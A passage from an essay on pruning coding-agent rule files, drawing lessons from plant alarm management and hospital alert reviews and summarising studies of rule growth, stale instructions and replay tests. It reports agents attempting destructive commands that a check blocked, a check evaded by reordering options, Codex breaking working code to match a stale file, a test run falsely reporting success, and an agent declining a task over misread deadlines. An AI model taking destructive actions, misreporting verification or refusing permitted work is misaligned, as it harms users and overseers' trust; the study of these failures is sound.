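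The review had ten steps. The volunteer studied the alert's logic, firing data and history, then read a sample of cases in which clinicians had not accepted it and wrote to the people who received it most often. After checking the clinical evidence, the volunteer asked whether the alert should exist and, if so, how to improve it. The remaining steps were to consult the affected departments, make the change, test it, and monitor it after release. McCoy and colleagues advise making one or a few changes at a time and keeping old versions so that staff can undo a bad change.

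According to VUMC News' *VUMC Clickbusters program helps reduce EHR alerts* (2022), the volunteers eliminated some alerts, changed when or for whom others fired, and left some unchanged. They competed for prizes based on their overall effect on the system, which could have encouraged them to cut too much, but the programme's sponsors or a clinical committee had to decide on each recommended change.

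Vanderbilt's task was easier than the Dutch one in some ways, partly because it did not require unanimity. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* lists alerts from the programme, such as a warning against giving live vaccines to patients with weak immune systems. Staff could also rewrite the conditions for an alert like that, whereas the Dutch respondents had to say yes or no to switching off an alert for everybody.

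Most alerts that fire too often probably need fixing more than deleting. *Why do users override alerts?* gives bad timing as a valid reason for not accepting an alert, and a hospital can fix the timing without losing the warning. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts*, another hospital study, recommended switching off only four alerts and refining others in 14 ways, and estimated that this would eliminate 32% of the irrelevant alerts.

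McCoy and colleagues measured the changes to alerts and how often the alerts fired, which don't show whether patients were better off. The study also had no comparison hospital. Clickbusters is good evidence that a hospital can organize a careful review of its alerts, but weaker evidence that fewer alerts made patients safer.

### Who takes the blame for a removal

Fear of liability is a common-sense reason to keep even weak alerts. If a hospital switches one off and the drug combination it covered later injures a patient, the patient's lawyer can name who approved the removal and when. If the hospital keeps a thousand weak alerts and a physician clicks past an important one, the hospital can use its log to show that the physician overrode the warning, which shifts much of the blame to the physician. A company that supplies alerts to many hospitals has a similar motive to include everything.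 US federal regulations have also required hospitals to enable interaction checks, as McCoy and colleagues note, but a hospital can run a check without interrupting the prescriber over every result.

Leaving every alert on is also a decision with consequences. McCoy and colleagues remind reviewers that "the status quo is not necessarily safe". An alert log that protects a hospital in one case might count against it in another, by showing that the hospital knew for years that prescribers dismissed nearly every alert. A written review with evidence and reasons could be a better defence than a long list of warnings that nobody reads. How a court would see this depends on the country and the facts.

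The reply also depends on how much attention the removal restores. In an invented example, a hospital's weak alerts prevent one injury a year. Its serious alerts appear 200 times a year, and each one that a prescriber overrides has a 5% chance of leading to an injury. Removing the weak alerts would then prevent as many injuries as it causes if acceptance of the serious ones rose by ten percentage points, because 200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1. At Brigham and Women's clinics, switching off the lowest tier raised acceptance of the most severe alerts by only 3.6 points. With that gain, the removal in the example would prevent about one injury every three years and cause three. Making the weak alerts non-interruptive would be better, and would also keep a record that the warning was available.

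People who maintain rule files face the same lopsided incentive on a smaller scale. Colleagues can easily blame whoever deleted a rule for the next failure, but nobody traces a failure to an extra rule that made the agent overlook another. Liu and colleagues cite a study of 1,867 repositories by Chakrabarti, in which rule files more than doubled in size over their lives and deletions became rarer as the files aged. Blame may partly explain this, though the rules that survive may also be the better ones. A rule file's author, unlike a hospital, can test a deletion on a copy before anyone depends on the result.

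### Why compliance doesn't measure value

Liu and colleagues studied the agent equivalent of deleting whatever people ignore. In their model, a rule file's author sees whether each rule applied in a session and whether the agent followed it, then deletes the rule with the lowest compliance. They prove that this policy can't distinguish useful rules from harmful ones. In their example, two rules each apply in half of all sessions, and loading either one reduces a session's value by 0.001.

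| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance when the file has both rules | 10% | 80% |
| Compliance when the file has only this rule | 50% | 89% |
| Gain each time the agent follows it | 1 | −0.05 |
| Value per session of a file with only this rule | 0.249 | −0.023 |

With both rules, the file is worth 0.028 per session. The policy deletes rule A because the agent mostly ignores it, but the agent ignores it partly because of dilution from rule B. Without rule A, the file is worse than an empty one. Deleting rule B instead would make the file about nine times as valuable as it is with both rules.

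More data makes this worse. The compliance record would look the same if rule A were harmful and rule B useful, because it doesn't depend on the gains. A longer record only makes the author more certain which rule the agent ignores. The bound in Liu and colleagues' proof gives the policy at least a 98.5% chance of deleting rule A once each rule has applied in 20 sessions.

They compare this with deleting a rule the first time a reviewer sees it do harm. That policy never deletes rule A, which does no harm. If the reviewer notices a quarter of the harm that rule B does, rule B has an 88% chance of being deleted within 20 sessions. But the policy fails to delete rules that do a little good and take up too much room. In another version of the example, rule B brings a gain of 0.05 and reviewers never have a reason to flag it, yet removing it would raise the file's value from 0.068 to 0.249.

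Low compliance is still a reason to review a rule. Other rules may distract the agent from it, its wording may be unclear, or it may never have suited the project. If the rule guards against severe damage, low compliance is a reason to add a code check. High compliance can also mislead, because an agent that would have behaved correctly without the rule still gets a perfect score. To find out whether the rule makes a difference, the author has to compare results with and without it.

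### Rules that cover for each other

Even that comparison can go wrong if the author removes one rule at a time. Suppose a file contains "Do not edit a test to make it pass" and, further down, "When a test fails, fix the cause in the source code," and that either rule alone would prevent most failures.

| Rules in the file | Runs in which the agent changes the failing test |
|---|---|
| Both | 5% |
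| Only the ban on editing tests | 5% |
| Only the instruction to fix the source | 5% |
| Neither | 40% |

Removing either of the two rules from the full file makes no difference, but removing both increases failures eightfold. Zhang and colleagues' removal test carries the same risk. Eleven of their rules made little difference when removed one at a time, but deleting them all may not be safe.

When two rules prevent the same failure, the simplest way to avoid deleting both is to make each deletion final before testing the next. The second test then runs without the first rule, so the author discovers that the remaining one matters. The rule tested first is the one that gets deleted, so it makes sense to start with the longer or vaguer one. Another way is to group the rules by the failure they prevent and test removing each group as a whole. Testing every possible pair would take too many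 runs, but usually only a few rules concern the same failure.

Some overlap is deliberate, as when an author keeps a short written rule alongside a code check. If a test shows that removing either one causes no failure, the author may have intended that redundancy for a severe risk.

Liu and colleagues give an example of the opposite mistake, in which testing removals one at a time keeps two bad rules. Each time the agent follows either rule, the session's value falls by 1, and loading a rule lowers it by 0.01. With both rules in the file, the agent follows each 13.5% of the time and the file's value is −0.29. If one is deleted, the agent follows the other 36.8% of the time and the value falls to −0.38. Deleting either rule alone therefore looks like a mistake, but deleting both raises the value to zero. This can happen only if adding a rule reduces the total number that the agent follows.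 In their experiment with real models, the total fell this way only in files of more than 200 instructions, so the problem probably matters less for files of ordinary size.

### Six weeks in one repository

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) follows what happens to rules after someone adds them. The researcher studied their own repository of documents and small programs for a job search, language study and administrative deadlines. Three agent tools worked on it daily from 4 September to 15 October 2026 under the same AGENTS.md, on-demand skills and code checks. Whenever an agent made a mistake that could recur, the policy was to add a written rule or a check, but nothing in the system retired old rules or checks.

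Language models sorted the recorded failures in two separate passes, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi settled the disagreements. There were 118 failures in all.

| Kind of failure | Number | Known to have recurred after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation out of date | 48 | 13 |
| Wrong fact stated by an agent | 20 | 10 |
| Fault in the agent software or its provider | 14 | 4 |
| Conflict between copies of the files | 6 | 3 |
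| Destructive or risky action | 6 | 1 |
| Violation of an existing rule | 4 | 2 |
| Risk to secrets or privacy | 4 | 1 |
| Other, including crashes | 16 | 5 |

A failure counted as not having recurred only if at least seven days passed without a repeat and there was enough evidence to judge. Only eight met both conditions, and the outcome for the other 71 is unknown. Two audits on a single day produced 35 of the 48 documentation failures. Without that day, documentation would account for 13 of 83. Mistakes the researcher corrected in conversation but did not record are missing.

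The fix was a new or edited written rule in 23 cases and code in 38, while correcting the document was enough in the remaining 57. Some fixes caused new problems. The check on dangerous commands blocked a harmless edit that quoted a forbidden command, and a timer that synchronized the files every few minutes sometimes created conflicts while agents were working.

AGENTS.md grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then added a check that capped its length, and by the end of that day it was down to 1,927 words. The other rule text kept growing because rules had moved into skills and into rule files for particular folders. The total rose from 4,921 words at the start to 17,366 on day 18. A manual clean-up on day 20 cut it to 11,877. By day 41, AGENTS.md had 1,435 words, but the total was back up to 15,122, about three times the original.

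The cap reduced what every session had to load, but it didn't show which rules were worth keeping. Agents often fail to open the on-demand text they need, so moving a rule there sometimes amounts to removing it, without anyone having checked whether it can be spared.

An agent ran a monthly audit to look for outdated statements. In a test on 47 known cases, a single run by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found about half, and nine runs by three models all missed the same 12. Nearly everything the audits reported was correct. They were good at spotting references to files that no longer existed, but poor at noticing outdated deadlines or wrong descriptions of what a program did. Such an audit could help an author find rules to delete, such as a rule about a program the project has dropped, but a clean report wouldn't show that the remaining rules are current.

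### Replaying five failures

Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested whether old fixes still had an effect, using replay tests, which rerun a task that once failed with and without the fix. For each of five failures, one copy of the repository had the files as they stood just before the fix, and another had the same files plus the fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted each task three times in each copy. The table shows how often the old failure came back.

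| Original failure | Fix | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left old counts of skills in the documents after adding one | Code check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Used an em-dash in a cover letter | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Ran a command that wiped unsaved notes | Code check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
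| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined | Declined |

Only the outdated counts came back. The check rejected the agent's first attempt and printed the lines that were wrong, and the agent corrected them.

Some of the rules for the three failures that did not return are safer to delete than others. In the reversed-decision test, the agent read the newest entry first in all six runs, so it seems not to have needed the rule. In the em-dash test, two rules covered the same failure. Both copies contained a written ban on em-dashes, and only the code check differed. The agent may have avoided em-dashes because of the ban, so deleting both the ban and the check could bring them back.

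No run in the destructive-command test tried the command, so the check had nothing to block. That result alone is not enough reason to drop the check, because a single replayed task gave little idea of how often it would act. In 74 ordinary sessions over about three and a half weeks, the same program blocked 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders and all four attempts to overwrite the project's shared history, though some of those blocks may have been false alarms.

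The fifth test failed because another rule told the agent to put off optional work when a deadline was near. The agent read the real date from the computer, which made the deadlines in the old files look imminent, and it declined the task in all six runs. The test did run on an older model, Sonnet 4.5. The agent overestimated the time in two of three runs both with and without the written rule being tested, so that rule had no visible effect.

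Older models still used em-dashes, in 2 of 12 letters by Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5. The code check was active for one of those two letters and caught it. A check that looks unnecessary on the newest model may still be needed if an older or cheaper model does some of the work.

### How many clean runs are enough

The 30 sessions on Sonnet 5.5 took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends repeating such tests whenever the model changes, which is easy to justify at that price.

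However, three runs per condition are far too few to justify deleting a rule. Even the clearest result, three failures out of three without the check and none out of two with it, has a p-value of 0.10. If a failure doesn't occur in three runs, its true rate could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. The table shows how many runs without a failure would rule out lower rates, at 12 cents a run.

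| To rule out a failure rate above | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 3 | $0.35 |
| 10% | 29 | $3.40 |
| 1% | 299 | $35 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | $350 |

More runs would not remove the study's other limits. All the data come from one person's repository, and that person designed the rules, chose the failures to replay and resolved the disputed classifications. The original failures happened with Claude Opus models and in Antigravity, another agent tool, while the main replay used Sonnet. If a failure didn't recur, the newer model may have been better, or the reconstructed task may have lacked the original trigger.

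How many runs a deletion needs depends on what the rule protects. After $n$ clean runs without rule $i$, the agent's failure rate when the rule applies is at most about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. By the earlier formula for a rule's worth, the rule then prevents an average loss of at most $3p_iL_i/n$ per session, where $p_i$ is the chance that the rule applies and $L_i$ is the loss from a violation. If deleting it saves $s_i$ per session, the author can delete it with reasonable confidence once

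$$n \geq \frac{3\,p_i\,L_i}{s_i}.$$

Suppose a ban on em-dashes applies in one session in five, a violation wastes a minute, and deleting the ban saves 0.05 minutes per session. Twelve clean runs would be enough to justify deleting it. The database rule in the previous section's example applied in one session in 100, a violation wasted 100 hours, and not loading the rule saved 0.1 minutes per session. Justifying its deletion would take 1,800 clean runs. Those runs would also have to cover many different situations in which an agent might delete a database, and inventing the situations would be harder than paying for the runs.

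### A removal procedure

To choose candidates for removal, the author can start as the reviewers at Vanderbilt did, with the rules that impose the largest burden. For an agent, these are the long rules that load in every session and the rules that apply to the same piece of work as many others. The author can also review rules that mention files or programs the project no longer has, and rules that the agent often ignores, though an ignored rule may still be needed. The author then groups the candidates by the failure they prevent and sorts the groups by how often that failure would occur and how much damage it would do.

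| | Frequent, minor failure | Rare, severe failure |
|---|---|---|
| What justifies deletion | The failure stays away in about 30 replays without the whole group of rules | The danger no longer exists, or a tested code check covers all of it |
| If a replay isn't practical | Delete the rule for a trial period and watch | Keep the rule |
| What to do about low compliance | Rewrite the rule or delete it | Add a code check |
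| When to restore a deleted rule | After a second failure on a different task | At the first sign of an attempt, before any damage |

Deleting a rule on trial works when the failure it prevents is frequent and minor, because evidence arrives quickly and each mistake does little harm. If the agent makes the mistake in one session out of ten without the rule, there is a 96% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 sessions. If the failure is rare and severe, the first evidence that the rule was needed could be the loss of a database.

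A rule against a rare but severe mistake can become unnecessary. The project may have shut down the database it protects, or the agent may have lost permission to change that database. Before replacing the rule with a code check, the author should try the forbidden action in several ways on a disposable copy. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository, the check on destructive commands caught the usual form of one command but missed it when an extra option came before the key word. If the rule has to stay, the author can often shorten it, merge it with a near-duplicate or move only its background into a file the agent reads when needed.

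The author can remove minor rules in small batches, one at a time, so that if something gets worse, they know which batch to restore. They should remove each severe rule on its own. When the project switches to a new model, the author reruns the replays for the minor rules kept last time, and for any deleted rules whose failures would do serious damage if they returned.

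## Records, measurements and control of changes

The benefits of a single clean-up don't last. In the repository that Hassanzadeh Aliabadi followed, the rule text grew by more than a quarter in the three weeks after a manual clean-up. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that alarm systems also get worse over time unless somebody manages them. Plants therefore keep a record of each alarm, measure how the system performs, and require approval for changes.

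### The master alarm database

The rationalization team records its decisions in a master alarm database. E2G's *Reduction of Nuisance Alarms by Implementing the Alarm Management Lifecycle*, an article from an engineering consultancy, describes what the team should enter. The entry below, for the steam generator's low-water alarm, uses invented details.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Likely cause | The feedwater pump has failed |
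| Consequence if nobody acts | The tubes run dry and overheat |
| Time available | About 15 minutes |
| Operator's action | Start the back-up pump |
| How to confirm the alarm | Compare the second level sensor |
| Priority | Medium |
| Limit and its basis | 30% full, which leaves 15 minutes at normal output |
| When it is active | While the generator is running |

The team also records in the database why it removed an alarm. Without a note that an alarm on the second level sensor would duplicate an existing one, a later engineer might think its absence was a mistake and put it back.

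The article's author recalls a plant where a detector for oil in the water returning to the boilers failed so often that the operator had learned to ignore it. When it correctly detected oil, the operator silenced the alarm, and a boiler shut down a few hours later. In E2G's view, a documented response and a way to cross-check the reading would have led to a very different outcome. The cross-check might have helped, but the operator already knew how to respond by diverting the oily water. Repairing the detector would probably have helped more than improving the alarm's written record.

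### Routine measures, approval and audit

Besides the alarm rate, plants track several signs of trouble. The IChemE Safety Centre gives these limits for large plants with a central control room.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms that have stood for more than a day | Under 5 | Over 20 |
| Share of all alarms from the ten most frequent | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Chattering or fleeting alarms | None | Over 5 |
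| Share of time in flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |

A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly in a short time, and a fleeting one comes and goes quickly without repeating. The usual causes are faulty hardware or a missing delay or deadband. With a deadband, an alarm that sounds when a tank is 80% full might clear only when the level falls to 78%, so small ripples around 80% don't keep setting it off.

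A plant can keep its ten most frequent alarms under 1% of the total only if at least 1,000 different alarms sound, because no other alarm can then produce more than 0.1%. A small plant may not have that many, and the Centre advises such plants to adjust the limits. At one site, Guy found that four alarms produced 74% of the entries, far above even the 5% limit.

For an existing plant, the Centre suggests starting with the alarms that repeat most and reviewing the whole list only if the measures stay poor. But if too many alarms have high priority, it advises a full review immediately, because changing priorities one at a time can make the problem worse. E2G is more sceptical of starting with the ten most frequent alarms, and expects limited benefit from this without an alarm philosophy and a consistent review.

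A plant can also estimate a change's effect before making it, by recalculating the past month's or year's alarms as if the change had been in place. At Guy's site, removing the four most frequent alarms from the 92-day record would have cut the daily average from 348 entries to about 90. This method estimates only the number of alarms, not whether operators would have responded faster.

After the team agrees on a change, the change goes through an approval process, and a large redesign also requires a hazard study. Auditors regularly look for problems that the counts miss, partly by interviewing operators. They could also compare the control system's actual settings with the database to find an alarm that someone disabled by mistake, like the one for the gas detector at Toledo.

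### Who looks after a clinical alert

Change control is harder in a hospital because many changes come from outside. When a database supplier changes the severity level of a drug pair, the hospital's alerts can change without anyone at the hospital deciding to change them. In one American system, the supplier moved the pair simvastatin and ketoconazole from the lowest severity level to the highest. Brigham and Women's clinics got about five times as many interruptive alerts after replacing their records software.

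Each alert needs an owner at the hospital who hears about the supplier's changes, such as a pharmacist for interaction alerts. The owner should track how often the alert fires and how often prescribers override it, and check a sample of cases to see whether the prescribers were right. The owner should review the alert after any change to the database, the software or the clinical evidence, and by a fixed date even if nothing changes. Vanderbilt's Clickbusters programme included some of this, but its three-month rounds don't by themselves give every alert a permanent owner.

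### Growth, rewrite and regrowth

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) split the rule files in 1,867 public repositories into individual instructions and matched them from one version to the next, which gave 247,694 instruction lifetimes. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled, growing by 226%.

Growth varied widely among files. By one of the study's checks, the median file with more than one version grew by only about 19%, so a minority of files must account for much of the 226% average. Among repositories with more than one version, 64% gained instructions and 27% lost them. At the end of its history, the median file held 39 instructions.

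Wholesale rewrites removed 67.2% of the instructions that disappeared. Chakrabarti defines a wholesale rewrite as a single commit, or saved change, that removes at least three quarters of a file's instructions. Only 5% of the notes on these commits mentioned that the file was too long. In 60% of the cases where developers added an instruction that restated an earlier one, they were restoring something a rewrite had removed.

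The study also reports that files grow faster after a rewrite, at 4.8% per commit compared with 2.8% before. This result comes from only 52 files, and the later rate is higher partly because the files are shorter after a rewrite. In number of instructions, growth was slower after the rewrite. Relative to its length just before the rewrite, the median file gained about 21% over the ten commits before it and 12% over the ten after.

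### Forgetting and its rivals

Outside rewrites, developers were less likely to delete an instruction the longer it had been in the file. Chakrabarti describes the chance of deletion at the $a$-th later commit to the file as

$$h(a)=s\,e^{-ba},$$

with estimates of $s=0.072$ and $b=0.222$. That makes the chance about 5.8% at the first later commit, 3% at the fourth and 0.8% at the tenth. An instruction escapes deletion forever with probability

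$$\prod_{a\geq 1}\bigl(1-s\,e^{-ba}\bigr)\approx 0.745.$$

If this is right, about three in four instructions stay until someone rewrites the file, and the file grows in proportion to the number of instructions people add. The 74.5% estimate depends on whether the curve keeps falling in the same way beyond the histories the study observed.

The proposed cause is that people forget why they added the instruction. Someone who remembers the reason can check whether it still holds. Someone who doesn't has to test what happens when the instruction is removed. Because one instruction can hide the effect of removing another, a complete test would try every subset of the file, which for 39 instructions is about 550 billion subsets. In practice, the job is easier, since testing the deletions one after another takes only 39 tests, though it may not find the shortest file that works.

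Chakrabarti compared forgetting with several other explanations.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions become outdated | Older ones are deleted more often | Older ones were deleted less often |
| Weak instructions go early and good ones remain | A particular slower decline | A worse fit than forgetting |
| People spend a fixed effort on a growing file | The number of deletions stays flat | Doubling the file's size raised deletions by about two thirds |

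After allowing for file size, the chance of deletion still fell with age. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. They may have remembered the reasons for their own instructions better, or felt freer to delete their own work.

The evidence that weak instructions aren't simply deleted early is less decisive than the study's summary suggests. Under the main curve-fitting method, that explanation fit worse than a constant chance of deletion. Under a second method, it explained 54% of the variation, not far below the 66% explained by forgetting. Nobody asked the developers what they remembered, so forgetting is an inference from the timing of deletions. Fear of blame could produce a similar pattern if deleting an old rule that has caused no trouble feels harder to justify than undoing a recent one.

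### Comments that record the reason

Chakrabarti then tested whether writing down the reason helps, using IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as an exact word count. Chakrabarti hid the requirements. In each round, one model wrote a response, and a second model, the maintainer, received vague complaints such as "the response's word count is off" and could add or delete instructions. The maintainer kept no memory between rounds. In one version of the experiment, it could leave a comment beside each instruction for the maintainer in the next round, while the model that wrote the responses saw only the instructions.

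Claude Haiku 4.5 played both roles in 184 tasks of 51 rounds each. Excess size is the size of the final prompt relative to the benchmark's original instructions, which average 2.2 per task.

| What the maintainer could read | Instructions at the end | Excess size | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comments | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Comments recording the reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

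Recording reasons in comments eliminated almost all the excess instructions without lowering compliance, but compliance was poor with or without the comments. The original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements, and an empty prompt met 22.2%. The maintainer that read the reasons ended with about the right number of instructions, but evidently not the right ones.

A shorter run of 15 rounds shows why prompt size alone is a poor measure. Maintainers that read comments from unrelated tasks also produced very short prompts, but the share of requirements these prompts met was 5.1 percentage points lower than for prompts from maintainers that read their own comments. Irrelevant comments can apparently lead a maintainer to delete parts of the prompt it should keep.

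In the successful format, each comment recorded the failure that prompted the instruction, a guess at the requirement with its evidence, what would prove the guess wrong, and which guesses earlier rounds had ruled out. Replacing this with a free-form account lost nearly all of the reduction in prompt size. Showing the comments to the model that wrote the responses led to longer prompts and didn't improve compliance. This suggests that a rule's history can stay out of the agent's context. It doesn't contradict the case for explaining rules to an agent, because a word-count rule leaves nothing for the agent to judge.

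Comments had more room to help when a more capable model maintained the prompt. In a smaller test without comments, prompts maintained by Haiku 4.5 ended 68% too long, and those maintained by the much more capable Claude Opus 5 ended 572% too long. Comments reduced the excess for Opus 5 by 351 percentage points. A team that lets a capable agent edit its own rule file may therefore need such records more than a team that edits the file by hand.

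These prompts were tiny, with constant feedback and requirements that never changed. For a test closer to ordinary use, Chakrabarti took 11 real rule files that their owners had later rewritten. One model reconstructed the missing reasons from each project's history, and another pruned the old file with or without those reasons. Two other models then judged how well Haiku 4.5 followed the instructions in the owners' rewritten files on 37 tasks.

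| Version of the file | Average instructions | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the rewrite | 111.4 | 42.1% |
| The owners' rewrite | 27.4 | 37.5% |
| Pruned without comments | 104.7 | 37.6% |
| Pruned with comments | 92.4 | 44.2% |

The study's headline improvement of 17.7% is the last row's gain over the owners' rewrite. The gain over leaving the old file alone was only about two percentage points. The scoring counted only instructions that the owners had kept, so deleting anything else could not lower the score. Chakrabarti recommends keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety rules from automatic pruning.

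### What developers change, and why

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed 99 developers who use AI coding tools and examined 1,540 rule changes in open-source projects. In the survey, 78% of developers said they change rules to correct the AI's mistakes, but only 6% of the 504 changes with a clear reason in the project history were corrections. More than half of those 504 changes extended the rules to new parts of the project or added background information.

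Cai and colleagues suggest that developers remember frustrating mistakes better than routine updates. Alternatively, developers may add a rule after a mistake without mentioning the mistake in the commit message. Only a small share of the 2,140 people invited responded. Most of the projects, which the respondents did not necessarily work on, had only one or two contributors.

When developers made a correction, they added a new rule in 22 of 32 cases and edited an existing one in only seven. Adding rules this way can leave a file with three versions of the same prohibition. Deletions made up 296 of the 1,540 changes, but only 26 of them (9%) had a clear reason, compared with 38% of additions and edits. Part of that gap exists because the researchers told the models that screened the changes to be strict about unexplained deletions. Still, a later maintainer would struggle to tell from most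 of these deletions whether the rule was obsolete or just annoying.

Changes to security rules were rare, but 13 of the 21 were deletions. Cai and colleagues think developers give up on vague rules such as "write secure code" and rely on testing tools instead. Deleting the rules would make sense if the tools covered the same risks, which developers could confirm in a record of the deletion.

For 160 rules that a program could in principle check, the project's files complied 49% of the time before the rule change and 72% afterwards. The study can't establish that the rule caused the improvement, since a developer may have corrected the code by hand in the same commit. Compliance was highest, at 76%, in the commit that changed the rule and had fallen to about 65% four or five commits later. A check made on the day of the change would therefore overstate later compliance.

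### Rules that no longer match the project

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, searched rule files for references to code that no longer exists, such as a renamed function, and flagged possible cases in 23% of 356 repositories. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked 41,090 mentions of files and folders in 3,346 projects and estimated that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the projects' README files.

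These results are compatible because the median project mentioned nine paths. If each path has a 2.2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of such projects would contain at least one error. Most references are correct, but an agent working on many projects will regularly encounter one that isn't.

Rules about which parts of a program may use which other parts were much less accurate. Ghimire and Damian confirmed that the code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18%) on the day they were written, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken. The rules often described a design that the team wanted but did not have.

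An outdated rule can override the code an agent is working on. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the rule file asked for one convention and the existing code used another. Claude Code and Codex followed the file in 90% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but mostly followed the file anyway. Codex changed working code to fit the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and in 17 of those the change broke the project's original tests. Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behavior to training, in which models learn to rank instructions above anything they read through a tool.

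They then added a sentence to the user's instructions that gave existing code precedence over documentation. The agents now followed the code in 91% of choices, and all the tests passed. But the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. When a team has just written a rule to replace an old practice, the code is the outdated source, and an agent following the same sentence would continue the old practice. At least some of the 33 broken rules that Ghimire and Damian found were probably of this kind. An author can avoid the problem by stating whether a line describes the code or requires a change to it.

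Some outdated rules do harm that doesn't show up in the finished work. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real projects and had agents fix bugs with each one left unchanged, corrected or removed. In 732 runs, the agents fixed nearly every bug under all three conditions. But when the file gave an old location for the tests, agents used it in 78 of 80 runs. With the old location, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a third more tool calls than with the correct one, roughly two more per run. In 19 of its 40 runs, its first check of the fix ran no tests, but the command still reported success.

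No agent corrected the file, so the same problem would have recurred in the next session. For Sonnet, removing the test command saved few calls compared with leaving it outdated, because the agent had to work out how to run the tests. An outdated instruction may therefore need to be corrected rather than deleted. Mehtiyev and colleagues detected no extra effort for the other two instructions, but the agents never used one of them because their tasks didn't require it.

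A project can catch some of these errors when the code changes. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a program that compares recent changes with a list of which document covers which part of the project. If the code has changed but its document hasn't, the program warns the agent at the start of the session. The project added it after outdated documents had misled agents at least twice. A warning doesn't establish that the document is wrong, so a busy project could receive many warnings that need no action.

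### Rules that contradict each other

Rules can also conflict because different people added them at different times. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) describes a project whose file had a rule to put components in `packages/ui/components` and, a few lines later, another to create them in `packages/components`. An automatic search flagged 28 files as having conflicts, and manual review confirmed 16.

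*Arbiter* (2026) describes a tool that looks for such conflicts in system prompts. In one coding agent's prompt, it found an instruction to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool and another never to use it while committing code. It also found 13 cases in which the prompt repeated a rule with slightly different wording. The two to-do list instructions may be a general rule and its exception, in which case adding "except when committing" to the first would resolve the conflict.

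The tool would have needed about 15,680 comparisons to check every pair of the 56 passages for five types of problem. It cut this to between 100 and 200 by comparing only passages that cover the same subject and meet a few other conditions. Before adding a rule, a person can similarly read only the existing rules for the same action. If one already covers the case, editing it is better than adding another.

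### The record for a rule

An agent rule needs a record much like an alarm's. An invented example of such a rule is "Run only the tests for the module you changed. The full suite takes 25 minutes."

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent has changed code and is about to test it |
| Consequence | Up to 25 minutes lost each time |
| Reason | The agent ran the full suite three times in each of two unrelated tasks |
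| Owner | The developer who maintains the tests |
| Model version | The model that made the mistake, and the latest one tested |
| Test | Replay both tasks without the rule and count full runs |
| Review date | In six months, or sooner if the model or the tests change |

The reason for a rule is the entry most easily forgotten. If Chakrabarti's explanation is right, people forget half of the reasons within about three changes to the file, so the author should write the reason down when adding the rule. It should name an actual failure or a specific hazard, because a later reader couldn't check a reason like "improves efficiency".

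This rule also contains a fact that can go out of date. If someone speeds up the full suite to two minutes, the rule may do more harm than good by hiding failures in other modules, so the owner should be the person who would know about such a change. The model version also helps show when the rule may be out of date, because a newer model may no longer make the mistake.

The record can stay in a separate file that the agent doesn't load. When someone deletes the rule, its record should remain, with the reason for the deletion and any test results. Otherwise, the next person to see the failure may add the rule again without knowing that someone had already tried it. For a minor rule, the reason, owner and review date may be enough. Filling in seven fields for a spelling preference would take more time than the rule saves, and developers would soon stop filling them in.

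Changes to the file can go through the same review as changes to the code. The reviewer checks the record and looks for existing rules that the new rule duplicates or contradicts. A change to a rule that guards against severe damage should also need the owner's approval, even if the change only shortens the wording.

### What nobody counts

Many of the plant's routine measures have no counterpart for a written rule, because no one logs when the rule applied.

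| Plant measure | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|
| Alarms per ten minutes | None for written rules, but software can count requests for approval |
| Most frequent alarms | None for written rules, but a code check can count its blocks |
| Chattering alarms | A check that blocks the same action repeatedly in one session |
| Alarms standing for over a day | A violation that a check reports and nobody fixes |
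| Share of alarms at each priority | The share of rules with each label, but not how often each applied |
| Alarms that operators have shelved | Rules that someone has switched off, if the project keeps a list |

The same gap affects tests of proposed changes. A plant can test a new alarm limit on last month's readings, and a team can test a new code check on a log of past commands. But old sessions can't show what an agent would have done under different written instructions, so the team has to run the agent again.

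A second model could fill part of the gap by reading a sample of sessions and marking where each rule applied and whether the agent followed it. The sample would have to be large. Cai and colleagues used a model to look for occasions to check 240 rules in up to five commits before and after a change. They had to drop 80 of the rules because the commits on at least one side of the change contained no such occasion. They had chosen the rules because violations were easy to recognise.

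To see a rule apply 30 times, a reviewer would need about 150 sessions if it applies in one session in five, and about 3,000 if it applies in one in 100. Sampling can therefore measure compliance with everyday rules, but rare and severe ones need staged tests, such as the one with a disposable database.

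## A worked example with twelve rules

The rule file in this section and all its estimates are invented. The file belongs to a small company that takes restaurant bookings online and uses a coding agent to maintain and deploy its web service.

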